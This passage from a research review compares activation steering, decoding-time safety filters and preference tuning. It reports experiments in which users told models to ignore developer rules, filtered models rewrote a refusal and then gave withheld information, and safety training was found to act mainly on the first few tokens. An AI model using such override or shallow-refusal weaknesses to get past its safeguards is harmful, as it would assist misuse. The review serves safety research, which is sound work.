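Steering clearly outperformed prompting when users tried to override the developer's instructions. Wu, Yu and colleagues gave models 20 rules about what to avoid, then had users tell the models to ignore them. On Gemma 3 27B, steering scored 0.734 out of 2, compared with 0.275 for rules placed before the user's message and 0.135 for rules placed after it. In a separate test of ordinary concepts, where users didn't try to override the rules, prompting scored higher than steering, at 1.258 compared with 1.031.

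A possible reason is that steering can put a model into states that no prompt produces. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that adding a random vector almost always puts a realistically initialised model into such a state, and extends the result to trained models. This could also explain why strong steering causes gibberish, since the later layers receive activations unlike any they received in training.

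### Preference tuning through steering

A fixed steering vector changes one trait, while preference tuning changes many at once. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) tried to change many traits by steering, using a method called feature steering with reinforcement learning (FSRL). FSRL trains a small network, the adapter, to choose a different steering vector for every token, and leaves the language model's weights unchanged.

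The adapter reads the activation h at one layer and outputs an amount v to add to each feature of a sparse autoencoder. If D is the matrix that turns features back into activations, the method reduces to:

v = ReLU( W · h + b )  
new h = h + D · v

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training adjusts only W and b. On average, the adapter changed about 930 of roughly 65,000 features at a time. Keeping only the largest changes made the preference loss much worse, so a few fixed directions would not have been enough.

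Ferrao and colleagues started from the tuned version of Gemma 2 2B. They trained the adapter with SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model, and compared it with ordinary SimPO training of all the weights on the same preference data:

| Version | Preference loss (lower is better) | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 30.1% | 55.8% | 53.2% |
| FSRL | 2.73 | 38.1% | 58.5% | 30.4% |
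| Full SimPO | 2.19 | 50.3% | 61.4% | 4.4% |

Full training fitted the preferences better but destroyed nearly all of the model's ability at school maths, while FSRL kept more than half. The gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, may have come from learning the expected answer format rather than new knowledge, because the starting model scored only slightly above the 25 per cent that guessing would earn.

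FSRL's smaller drops in performance may also come mostly from fitting the preferences less closely, rather than from steering. An ordinary SimPO run stopped at a loss of 2.73 might have kept just as much maths ability. Without that comparison, the experiment can't separate the benefit of steering from the benefit of lighter tuning. The team also didn't ask people or a judge model which answers they preferred, or measure how varied the answers were.

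The method is more informative about what preference tuning teaches. The team sorted the autoencoder's features by their descriptions and checked which ones the adapter favoured. On prompts with preferred answers, the share of active features related to style and formatting rose from 24.4 to 25.1 per cent, while the share related to topics such as honesty and safety fell from 17.6 to about 15.9 per cent. These shifts are small, and the automatic labels for the second group agreed only moderately with human ones. Still, the shifts fit the theory that preference data rewards familiar presentation, which could make answers look more alike.

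### Side effects

On AxBench, increasing the steering strength always made models worse at following the request. At earlier layers, the steered concept also became less evident in the output once the strength passed a certain point. So a developer who wants more of a trait can't just keep raising the strength.

*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the problem to overlapping directions. If the directions for flattery and for agreeing with false claims have a cosine similarity of 0.3, a push of 10 units along the first also moves the activation 3 units along the second. The paper's method looks for a change that reaches the desired level of the target trait while disturbing other directions as little as possible. It gives more weight to directions along which the model's activations are usually large, whereas plain vector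 addition treats all the other directions as equally important.

Steering also works unevenly across concepts and prompts. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which many concepts did not respond to steering, and responses to some prompts shifted in the opposite direction even when the average effect was correct. They used steering to generate toxic, false, unfaithful or sycophantic answers for training safety classifiers, but only 41 of 136 steering set-ups led to a better classifier than prompting did. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model also gave better steering results than the 32-billion-parameter version, so larger models are not always easier to steer.

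The most worrying side effects are changes in behaviour that nobody meant to touch. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STR*, steered three tuned models towards corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction. They measured the probability that each model gave to the corrigible answer in two-choice questions, and how often it complied with 1,073 harmful requests. This table shows the results for difference-in-means steering at a strength of 2:

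| Model and version | Corrigible answer | Complied with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, unsteered | 77.1% | 11.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B, steered | 80.3% | 45.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B, steered with STR | 79.5% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, unsteered | 76.7% | 17.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, steered | 83.2% | 25.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, steered with STR | 82.2% | 14.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B, unsteered | 73.2% | 10.9% |
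| Gemma 3 12B, steered | 81.5% | 32.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B, steered with STR | 84.1% | 12.3% |

Ordinary steering made Gemma 3 4B only three points more corrigible but quadrupled its compliance with harmful requests. Perhaps the direction for accepting correction overlaps with one for doing whatever the user asks. Weaker steering might have raised harmful compliance less, but the team used the same strength throughout. Steering also lowered corrigibility in Llama 3.1 8B, from 76.7 to 74.1 per cent, even though the vector was trained directly to raise it.

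STR, or supervised transcoder replacement, reduces these effects by retraining the part of the model that receives the push. It replaces one block of one layer with a transcoder, a wider network in which only a few features are active at a time. Training has three goals:

- With steering on, the model should show more of the target trait.
- With steering on, its responses to a set of harmful requests should stay close to the original model's.
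- With steering off, it should behave like the original model.

The developer then freezes the transcoder and finds a new steering vector inside it by the usual method.

The protection carried over to three collections of harmful requests held out of training. But all three test the same kind of behaviour, so STR may not protect anything the developer forgot to include. Some of the gain in corrigibility came from the replacement itself, since installing the transcoder in Gemma 3 12B raised the score from 73.2 to 78.2 per cent before any steering. STR also needs its own training data and training run, so it loses some of the simplicity that makes steering attractive.

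Applying the vector differently can help without such retraining. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports tests on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B under hostile instructions to be dishonest or dismissive. Adding the same vector everywhere restored the desired behaviour. Two methods that account for where an activation already lies along the vector's direction worked about as well, preserved more of the models' abilities, and avoided a build-up of repetition over long conversations.

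### Has activation steering restored variety?

Nobody has yet shown that activation steering brings back the variety that tuning removes. The diversity experiments compare steered models with tuned models without steering, not with their base models, so they can't measure how much of the lost variety steering recovers.

Steering could instead make a model's answers less diverse, because a fixed vector pushes every answer the same way. *Test-time Diverse Reasoning by Riemannian Activation Steering* (2025) argues that this confines a model to a narrow range of behaviour. Deshpande and colleagues found that stronger steering consistently made OLMo 2's answers less diverse. They measured vocabulary and repeated word sequences in answers to different prompts, so their scores mainly reflect lexical diversity and are weak evidence of how much repeated answers to one prompt vary.

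By contrast, Cegin and colleagues found that steering at an early layer made generated training examples in 11 languages more diverse and often more useful. One of their vectors pointed from machine-translated text towards human-written text, and another pointed towards the target language. Steering Gemma 2 9B with the first vector, with no examples in the prompt, improved classifiers trained on its output by an average of 4.6 points on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 100. That figure is probably inflated, because the team chose the best steering strength for each language and task. The two studies used different models, layers and target traits, any of which could explain why one found a loss of diversity and the other a gain.

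#### A direction for creativity

In *CreativityNeuro*, Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026) tested steering vectors meant to produce unusual ideas. They used six tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and a psychological test that involves listing ten words as unrelated to one another as possible. For each model, the vector was the difference between activations on its best and worst lists.

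Without steering, each model's ten most common words made up 25.5 per cent of its output on average. "Galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the most common words in all three model families. Steering cut the top-ten share to 18.9 per cent and raised the average score to the 94th percentile of human results, compared with the 88th for prompting. The baseline score is not stated.

The benefit mostly did not carry over to other tasks. Steering reduced the average similarity between a model's answers by 6.6 per cent when the task was to suggest new uses for everyday objects, and by 3.0 per cent for game-show challenges. Human raters found no reliable improvement in originality or creativity on either task. A direction learned from word lists may make answers slightly less alike without making them more creative.

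The team's own method, CreativityNeuro, scored better with raters, but it changes weights instead of activations. It finds weights that matter more for creative prompts than for ordinary ones and multiplies them by a constant. People rated the resulting ideas as more original and surprising, though the new uses for objects were less practical. MMLU accuracy fell by about three points. When the team tried to protect the weights that mattered for MMLU, accuracy fell slightly further, which suggests that creativity and factual knowledge share some of the same weights.

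#### Pushing answers apart

A developer can also steer several answers to the same prompt away from one another. *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-time Stiefel Activation Steering* (Zhu, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) presents STARS, a method that generates the answers in parallel and computes a separate steering vector for each one at every token. The vectors have equal lengths and are at right angles to one another, and STARS chooses them to maximize the volume spanned by the steered activations.

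Suppose two answers have the same activation, (1, 0), so the area between them is zero. The steering vectors of length 0.5 that maximize this area move one activation to about (1.35, 0.35) and the other to about (1.35, −0.35), which raises the area to 0.96. The two answers can now develop differently, even though neither is steered toward a fixed target.

On a test of scientific ideas, GPT-4.1 mini gave each model a fluency score from 0 to 10 for the number and variety of its ideas. The table shows the stronger of two STARS settings:

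| Temperature | Qwen2.5 3B, sampling | Qwen2.5 3B, STARS | Llama 3.2 3B, sampling | Llama 3.2 3B, STARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.68 | 5.09 | 3.27 | 4.04 |
| 1.0 | 5.42 | 5.81 | 5.41 | 5.60 |

STARS helped most at a low temperature, where ordinary samples are nearly identical. But raising the temperature to 1 without STARS gave higher fluency than using STARS at 0.2, with little change in originality, feasibility or clarity. At a temperature of 1, STARS added only 0.2 to 0.4 points.

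The gains were much larger for software tests. Qwen3 1.7B wrote 20 tests for each program at a temperature of 1. Together, the tests ran 60 per cent of the programs' lines with ordinary sampling and 91 per cent with STARS. The share of tests that ran without an error also rose, from 12 to 42 per cent, so much of the extra coverage may have come from more working tests rather than more varied ones. STARS added no more than two seconds per question, but the largest models it was tried on had only 3 billion parameters.

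## Can steering keep a lightly tuned model safe?

Steering can greatly reduce how often a lightly tuned model helps with harmful requests. It works best on a model that already has some safety training, and the evidence on whether steering can replace that training is mixed.

A safe model should refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with a burglary. It should also keep harmful content, such as dangerous advice about a medicine, out of its answers to ordinary questions, and behave well in situations unlike any its developer prepared for. The experiments on steering mainly test refusal, often with prompts asking for help with crimes, weapons or manipulation. They provide little evidence about answers to ordinary questions, and none of them tests unfamiliar situations.

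### Filtering out tokens that are likely to lead to harm

Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, use a value function like the one in controlled decoding, but theirs predicts safety instead of reward. The value V of an unfinished answer is the probability that the complete answer will be safe if the model finishes it in its usual way. The developer sets a threshold, c, and the method repeats these steps for every token:

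1. The model draws a token from its usual distribution.
2. A scorer estimates V for the text with that token added.
3. If V is at least c, the method keeps the token.
4. If V is lower, the model draws up to 39 more candidates, and the method keeps the first one that passes. If none passes, it keeps the candidate with the highest V.

Except for the last resort in step 4, the filter sets the probability of every token whose value is below the threshold to zero and rescales the rest, so it changes nothing when every token passes. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent and values of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.20. With a threshold of 0.5, the probabilities become 62.5, 37.5 and 0 per cent. Controlled decoding at a strength of 10 would also almost eliminate the third token, but the other two would become 73 and 27 per cent. The filter keeps the relative odds of the permitted tokens,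 so it should affect the variety of the model's output less.

### The limit on needless interventions

An intervention is needless if the original answer would have been safe anyway. If the scorer knew the true value of V, this bound would hold:

share of safe answers changed ≤ c / (1 − c) · average of (1 − p) / p

Here p is the probability that the original model answers a given prompt safely, and the average is over the prompts that produced the safe answers. If p is 0.9 for every prompt, the filter changes at most 2.8 per cent of safe answers at a threshold of 0.2, 11 per cent at 0.5 and 44 per cent at 0.8.

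The proof uses the odds that an answer will turn out unsafe, divided by their starting value. Among answers that end safely, the average of this ratio stays at 1, so the ratio can reach 9 or more in at most one-ninth of them. When p is 0.9, the odds of an unsafe answer start at 1 to 9, so V can fall below 0.5 only if the ratio rises above 9. This gives the limit of 11 per cent of answers that end safely.

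In practice the scorer only estimates V. It is a small network that reads the language model's activations, and it learns from sampled answers that Llama 3.1 8B has labelled safe or unsafe. To allow for its errors, Einbinder and colleagues choose the threshold using conformal risk control. They run the scorer on a separate set of safe answers and record the lowest estimate each answer receives. The developer decides what share of safe answers, α, may be changed. If α is 5 per cent, they set the threshold so that just under 5 per cent of these lowest estimates fall below it.

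This guarantee holds even for a poor scorer, but only if later prompts and answers come from the same distribution as the calibration set. It limits how many safe answers the filter changes but not how many unsafe answers get through.

### How much safer the answers became

The team tested the method on Mistral 7B Instruct, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Gemma 4 E4B. The Mistral and Llama models had already gone through instruction tuning, so most of the evidence is about adding steering to a tuned model. The prompts came from three datasets for safety research, HH-RLHF, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF. This table gives results for HH-RLHF, where 84 per cent of answers were harmless without the filter:

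| Accepted share of safe answers changed (α) | Harmless | Helpful | Identical to the original answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 63.6% |
| 45% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 44.2% |
| 65% | 96.0% | 43.0% | 31.4% |
| 85% | 96.0% | 42.0% | 12.8% |

The lightest setting changed about 17 per cent of the answers but made them no safer overall. If it changed only 5 per cent of the safe answers, about three-quarters of the changed answers would have been unsafe without it, and many of those must have stayed unsafe. This can happen because a low threshold accepts any token that leaves even a small chance of a safe ending. Raising the harmless share to 96 per cent required a setting that changed more than two-thirds of answers. On BeaverTails, the same setting raised the harmless share from 86 to 92.5 per cent.

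The fall in helpfulness is hard to interpret because a lower score can mean that the filter worked. The judge model was told to count an answer as helpful if it did what the user asked, even when the user asked for help with a crime, and to count refusals as unhelpful.

Einbinder and colleagues compared their method, value-filtered decoding, with controlled decoding, ARGS and CARDS, using the same scorer for all four. Value-filtered decoding kept answers much closer in meaning to the original model's, while the other three methods changed every answer. It balanced safety and helpfulness about as well as the others or better on HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, but no better on PKU-SafeRLHF. The team did not measure how much repeated answers to the same prompt varied.

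Another experiment added random noise to the estimates of V to test the effect of scoring errors. Value-filtered decoding gave a higher share of harmless answers than controlled decoding in 14 of 15 comparisons. However, controlled decoding ran at a strength of 0.2, the weakest of the five used in the main experiments, and was already behind on all three datasets without noise. The result is therefore weak evidence that the filter is more robust to scoring errors.

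### Searching for an answer within a safety budget

*On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) presents InferenceGuard, a method that gives each answer a safety budget. A cost model scores the text for harm as the language model writes it, and InferenceGuard subtracts each score from the budget. If the budget is 10 and the first passage scores 4, the rest of the answer has about 6 left. The language model writes many candidate passages of 32 tokens. InferenceGuard ranks them by predicted reward, with a very large penalty for any that exceed the budget or seem likely to, then keeps the top quarter and repeats from those.

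The paper proves that an ideal version of the method would be safe "almost surely", meaning with probability 1. This version gives an infinite penalty to any answer that exceeds the budget. If such an answer had any chance of appearing, the average penalty would also be infinite, so a method with a finite average penalty can never produce one. The real method uses a finite penalty and a limited number of candidates, so it can still produce an answer that exceeds the budget.

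The team tested it on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF with two 7-billion-parameter models. Alpaca had only SFT, and Beaver had safety training as well. The best-of-N rows use the same safety budget:

| Model and method | Safe answers | Average reward | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, unsteered | 29.5% | 6.15 | 1.1 |
| Alpaca, best-of-500 | 65.7% | 7.78 | 145 |
| Alpaca, InferenceGuard | 91.0% | 6.81 | 71 |
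| Beaver, unsteered | 75.9% | 5.83 | 1.2 |
| Beaver, best-of-200 | 97.8% | 9.01 | 58 |
| Beaver, InferenceGuard | 100% | 10.27 | 39 |

The steered SFT model gave safe answers more often than the unsteered safety-trained model, which supports the proposal to tune less and steer more. But steering the safety-trained model produced safer answers with higher rewards, and did so faster. The best-of-N results suggest that safety training made acceptable answers common enough for a search to find. For about a third of the prompts, Alpaca, the SFT model, apparently wrote no answer within the budget in 500 attempts, while Beaver, the safety-trained model, almost always wrote one in 200.

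The same cost model guided the search and scored the results, so these figures show how well InferenceGuard did on the score that guided it. An independent judge might find harm that the cost model misses. Useless answers can also score well on safety. When Ji and colleagues steered Alpaca with ARGS and the cost model, 82 per cent of answers counted as safe, but the average reward fell to 0.19. Most ARGS answers were very short, and some were barely coherent.

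*C-SafeGen* (2026) works with larger units of text, checking an answer claim by claim during generation and sampling again if it goes too long without producing an acceptable claim. Like value-filtered decoding, it uses conformal methods, but it sets an upper limit on the risk of unsafe output rather than on the number of needless interventions. This limit also depends on later prompts resembling the calibration data.

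### A direct comparison with safety tuning

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* compares steering and safety tuning from the same starting point. The team fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B on example answers, then either tuned the resulting SFT models further for safety or steered them during generation. Separate models scored each answer's helpfulness and harm, and the steering methods combined the two scores:

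score = reward − μ · cost

The paper's method, LARA, uses 2,000 prompts with 20 sampled answers each to find the smallest penalty μ that keeps the average cost under a chosen limit. A larger penalty would give up helpfulness for safety that the developer did not require.

On 1,024 BeaverTails prompts, Safe-RLHF was the steered Llama model's strongest competitor and had the best overall balance of helpfulness and safety. Safe-RLHF is a form of RLHF that limits the average harmfulness score during training. According to the scoring models, best-of-20 with LARA was more helpful than SafeDPO, a safety-focused version of DPO, and about as harmless. GPT-4o mini rated the two about equally. Methods that steered token by token made answers safer but, according to the scoring models, less helpful than the SFT model's. GPT-4o mini rated CD-Q, one of those methods, more favorably than the scoring models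 did.

In the same experiment, best-of-20 on the Llama model had an average cost of −3.50 without a penalty, where lower means safer. A penalty of 0.6 lowered the cost to −4.13, and lowering it to −4.52 required a penalty of 17. Selection could not meet a limit of −5 with any penalty, because the SFT model did not write enough answers that safe.

A limit on the average harm score can also miss rare but severe failures. If 99 answers are very safe and one gives detailed help with a serious crime, the average may still meet the limit.

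### When protection during generation fails

The scorer and the threshold are separate from the language model's weights, so if a developer publishes the weights of a lightly tuned model, anyone can run it without that protection. Safety training stays in the weights when someone copies them, although further fine-tuning can weaken it, sometimes even when the new training data is harmless. This objection matters less for a company that runs the model only on its own servers.

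A scorer can also make mistakes in either direction. Einbinder and colleagues tested theirs on BeaverTails with a cut-off of 0.5. It caught 53 per cent of the answers that would turn out unsafe when it scored the first quarter of the text, and 71 per cent when it scored the second. In three of the paper's six published examples, the original model gave a safe answer and the filtered model gave an unsafe one. Typically the filter changed a few words in a refusal, and the model went on to give the information it had originally withheld. Llama 3.1 8B produced both the scorer's training labels and the final safety ratings, so the results may miss errors that the scorer and the judge share. The team agreed with Llama's ratings on 91 per cent of a sample of 280 answers.

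Unfamiliar prompts are a larger concern. Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF held up better than SFT on unusual instructions, but a steered SFT model may not share that advantage, because its safety depends on a scorer that may fail on new kinds of prompt. In each of the three main experiments, the team fitted its scorer or calibrated its method on the same dataset that supplied the test prompts, so none measured this risk. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* warns that its calibration may be sensitive to a mismatch between the calibration data and the prompts the model later receives. As a precaution, the team recalculated μ on 10,000 random resamples of the calibration data and used a value near the top of the range. This allows for chance variation among familiar prompts, but it can't show how the scorer will respond to kinds of request missing from the data.

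*Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) adds that decoding-time safety methods often make answers less useful and transfer poorly between models. A developer may therefore have to train and calibrate a new scorer for each model, which reduces the savings from lighter tuning. Steering a model for a purpose other than safety can also make it less safe, as the experiments on activation steering and corrigibility showed.

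### Safety training and the first few tokens

Safety training has a weakness too, because it acts mainly on the opening of an answer, as Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They gave 330 harmful instructions to base and tuned versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. The tuned Llama model began 96 per cent of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

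They then made the base models start with a refusal too, and let them continue freely. The table shows how often the answers were harmful:

| Opening words | Llama 2 7B base | Gemma 7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

A base model's training text contains many refusals, so when an answer starts with an apology, the model usually continues it with a sensible refusal. But a developer can't start every answer that way, so steering also needs a way to recognise which requests to refuse, which the tuned model has learned to do.

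Qi and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between each tuned model and its base model at every position in a set of harmful answers. It was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones, so once an answer has begun with harmful content, the tuned model continues it much as the base model would. They suggest that ordinary training does little to change this. People rarely write examples that begin with harmful advice and then refuse. In RLHF, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never samples a harmful opening, so it gets little training in recovering from one.

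Researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on a mix of ordinary instructions and 256 examples that began with part of a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal. The model became much better at stopping after it had started a harmful answer, and its win rate on AlpacaEval fell only from 51.8 to 49.5 per cent.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar gain from preference tuning in stages. Across three models, suppression of unsafe tokens between positions 20 and 100 averaged 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with staged tuning. Preference tuning therefore does not have to produce shallow protection. But making the tuning lighter without changing the data would not give a model more practice at recovering.

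A tuned model's activations may also indicate harm later in an answer, even when the model keeps writing. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer, then reads the model's activations on those tokens. These activations separate harmful from harmless text much more clearly than activations on the answer's own words, and the signal grows stronger as the answer gets longer. A steering method could use this signal to determine when to stop the answer. But the signal comes from the model's safety training, so it might be weaker in a lightly tuned model.

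### Does variety at the start weaken refusals?

According to *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, BACo, the method that switches between a base model and its tuned version, takes a smaller share of its words from the base model as an answer continues. Relying more on the base model early makes sense for a story, where an early choice of character or setting can change everything that follows. But safety training also has most of its effect at the start of an answer, so adding variety there could make refusals less reliable.

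Suppose the next word of a reply to a harmful request will decide whether the model refuses or complies, and that the tuned model would refuse 99 per cent of the time and the base model 10 per cent. If BACo lets the base model write that word, the chance of a refusal falls to 10 per cent. DeRa, which mixes the two models' logits, would refuse about 77 per cent of the time at a λ of 0.5. With either method, the tuned model might fail to correct a bad start, because its later tokens resemble the base model's.

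BACo always takes the first token from the tuned model, which may help. But many refusals and many other answers begin with "I", so whether the model refuses may depend on the second or third word.

This conflict is an inference from two separate findings, and no published experiment appears to have tested it directly. The BACo experiments did not test refusals of harmful requests. The paper acknowledges that more variety might amplify harmful output and recommends using BACo with ordinary content filters. A simple direct test would be to give BACo a standard set of harmful requests and count the refusals as the base model's share increases.

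The earlier ReDiPO results suggest that retraining, at least, can restore variety while keeping most refusals, perhaps because the method filters out unsafe answers first.

### Separate filters

A separate classifier can check the user's prompt, the model's answer or both, and block anything it classifies as too risky. Einbinder and colleagues give the example of Llama Guard, a language model that classifies prompts and answers. If the classifier blocks an answer, the user gets a standard refusal unless the developer's software asks the model to try again. Value-filtered decoding, by contrast, can redirect an answer while the model is still writing it, but this may damage an answer that was already safe.

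Unlike steering, a separate filter leaves every permitted answer exactly as the model wrote it, which helps a developer who wants variety. If the software samples again after each blocked answer, the permitted answers also keep their original relative odds, so a varied model stays varied within the filter's limits. Resampling becomes slow or impossible when the model rarely gives a safe answer, as the best-of-500 results for Alpaca suggest. Enough safety training to make good answers common would therefore help a filter as much as it helps steering.

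A filter also shares steering's main weaknesses. Its classifier can make mistakes, and the filter offers no protection when someone runs the model's weights without it.

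## Should training and steering be designed together?

Training and steering should probably be designed together, because tuning changes how well steering works, and the choice of steering method changes which training is best. Heavy training on one viewpoint can leave a model unable to adopt another when prompted to. Training that accounts for best-of-N sampling gives better final answers than ordinary RLHF, and training on many different goals can make a model easier to steer.

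### How one-sided tuning weakens prompting

Prompting works only if the model can infer what the prompt calls for. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested how tuning affects this ability. They used questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary flexible. Each question has two reasonable answers that reflect opposite cultural values. The questions cover six dimensions, including individualism versus collectivism and tolerance of uncertainty.

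For each dimension, the team trained one copy of a model towards each side, for 12 runs per set-up. They applied SFT to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4; DPO to GPT-4.1 mini; and RLHF to Llama-3.1. They trained on 1,417 multiple-choice questions and tested on another 1,536, including every question about work or family.

The team measured the model's default, steerability and recognition. The default is how often the model picks the trained side when the prompt is neutral. Steerability is the share of questions on which the model follows an instruction to take either side. Recognition is the share on which it can identify which answer expresses each side.

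After SFT, Llama-3.1 chose the trained side on every test question from familiar topics and on 99 per cent of those about work and family. Its steerability fell from 88 to 0.9 per cent, and its recognition fell from 76 to 11 per cent. Failure to identify the other side's answer explains the loss of steerability better than refusal to give that answer, since recognition also failed on most of the questions where steering failed.

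Dierking and colleagues then trained the collapsed models only to recognise which answer matched which side. Recognition rose to 94 per cent and steerability to 95 per cent, and the models still chose the trained side by default 90 per cent of the time. A developer may therefore be able to give a model a firm default without losing the alternatives. But the two kinds of prompt had similar wording, so some of the recovery may come from practice with the format. The repaired models also produced malformed text in about 13 per cent of their free-form answers.

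The loss was smaller when the models answered in their own words. A judge model rated these answers from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral. This table follows Llama-3.1 through SFT. In the second column, 7 means full agreement with the trained side, and in the third it means full agreement with the opposite side, which the prompt had asked for:

| Training updates | Neutral prompt | Prompt asks for the opposite side | Multiple-choice steerability |
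|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 6.28 | 88% |
| 48 | 5.54 | 5.94 | 27% |
| 1,314 | 6.11 | 4.89 | 0.7% |
| End of training | 6.09 | 5.12 | 0.9% |

The first 48 updates, about 3 per cent of the run, produced roughly three-quarters of the final change in the default but less than a third of the final loss in free-form steerability. This is good evidence for lighter tuning with fewer steps, at least for SFT.

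In a smaller test on political survey questions, steerability fell from 46 to 31 per cent after SFT, but recognition rose from 13 to 33 per cent. Recognition therefore can't explain every loss of steerability.

### Does a larger β protect steerability?

The paper defines β as the inverse of the KL penalty, so the values here are converted to the usual convention, in which a larger β means lighter tuning. With DPO, steerability and recognition stayed above 80 per cent at a β of 2 but fell below 25 per cent at 0.05. The default moved almost completely to the trained side at every β, so lighter tuning kept the model steerable without making its default more balanced.

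The RLHF results are less clear. On multiple-choice questions, models trained with a smaller β lost steerability faster. In free-form answers, the loss depended on the length of training, and models with a large β ended up slightly worse. Instruction-following scores fell from 6.28 before training to 5.38 at a β of 0.001 and 4.31 at a β of 0.1.

This resembles Kirk and colleagues' finding that a larger penalty did not preserve variety in summaries, but here the set-up may explain the result. The penalty applied only to the relative probabilities of the two permitted answers. A model could keep that ratio close to the original while moving most of its probability to other text, and at a β of 0.1 the final models gave the two answers only 19 per cent of their probability. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about an ordinary KL penalty, which covers every possible answer.

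Disagreement among annotators barely weakened the effect unless they were almost evenly split. Reward models trained on data in which 75 per cent of the preferences favoured one side gave the majority's answer the higher score on nearly every question. At a β of 0.001, the language model chose that side 93 per cent of the time, about as often as it did with unanimous data. With a 55 to 45 split, it chose the majority's side 70 per cent of the time.

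Real post-training combines many goals and rarely pushes this hard on a single value, so the experiments don't show how much steerability an ordinary chat model has lost. Dierking and colleagues cite more direct evidence from Sorensen and colleagues, who found that released instruction-tuned models were less steerable than their base models across a wide range of tasks.

### Can a stronger prompt make up for the loss?

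If a tuned model responds weakly to an instruction, a developer can amplify the response. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, do this for system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before a conversation. At each token, they run the model with the developer's system prompt and again with a default one such as "You are a helpful assistant". They then combine the two sets of logits:

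new logits = custom logits + α · ( custom logits − default logits )

This is the formula from Xia and Deng's SDA, with a fixed strength and a default prompt in place of no instruction. The team tested five tuned models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The table gives some of the results:

| Test | Model | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed formatting instructions | Llama 3.1 8B | 72% | 80% | 77% |
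| Refused off-topic questions | Llama 3.1 8B | 18% | 61% | 81% |
| Accepted on-topic questions | Llama 3.1 8B | 99% | 73% | 44% |
| Solved maths problems as a weak student | Qwen2.5 14B | 91% | 32% | 11% |
| Solved maths problems as a strong student | Qwen2.5 14B | 93% | 90% | 76% |

Amplification worked best where the instruction conflicted with the model's training to be helpful. Without amplification, Qwen2.5 14B solved maths problems about as well when told to act as a weak student as when told to act as a strong one. But a high α can exaggerate an instruction, so an assistant restricted to medical questions might start to refuse them. Scores for accepting on-topic questions fall for all five models as α rises, although the paper's text describes acceptance as stable.

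A more precise contrast reduced this problem. When Dong and colleagues replaced the default prompt with one describing an assistant that answers every question regardless of its role, Llama accepted 96 per cent of on-topic questions and refused 63 per cent of off-topic ones at an α of 3. But it refused only 5 per cent of off-topic questions written to trick it.

Amplification can only strengthen a response the model already has to the prompt. Suppose heavy tuning makes a model favour one viewpoint by 1,000 to 1, and an instruction to take the other side reduces the odds to 100 to 1. An α of 2 then brings them to 1 to 1. But if the model can't recognise what the instruction calls for, the odds may stay at 1,000 to 1, in which case no value of α changes them. By this reasoning, the method would help a moderately tuned model more than the collapsed models that Dierking and colleagues produced,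 but neither team tested the combination.

### Training a model to be steered

Lighter tuning is not the only way to protect steerability. A developer can also train on many different goals and tell the model which one applies. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, do this with a method called MO-ODPO. For each training prompt, the method:

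1. draws random weights for the goals, such as 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, and writes them at the start of the prompt;
2. samples two answers and scores each one with a separate reward model for each goal;
3. multiplies the scores by the weights, adds them up, and applies DPO with the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one.

In an invented example, answer A scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, and answer B scores 0.5 and 0.9. With weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, A wins by 0.78 to 0.58. With the weights reversed, B wins by 0.82 to 0.42. Because the preferred answer can change with the weights, the model needs them as part of its input. After training, a user can change the balance by changing the weights in the prompt, with almost no extra computation.

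The team trained two small versions of PaLM 2 on conversations and Reddit summaries, with two competing goals for each task. At nearly every balance between the goals, MO-ODPO scored higher on both than most of the other methods tested. The main exception, a method that trains a separate model for each goal and mixes their weights, scored higher on single goals but balanced the two goals less well. When Gemini 1.0 Ultra judged 1,000 answers, MO-ODPO's win rates were 3 to 15 per cent higher than those of the other methods.

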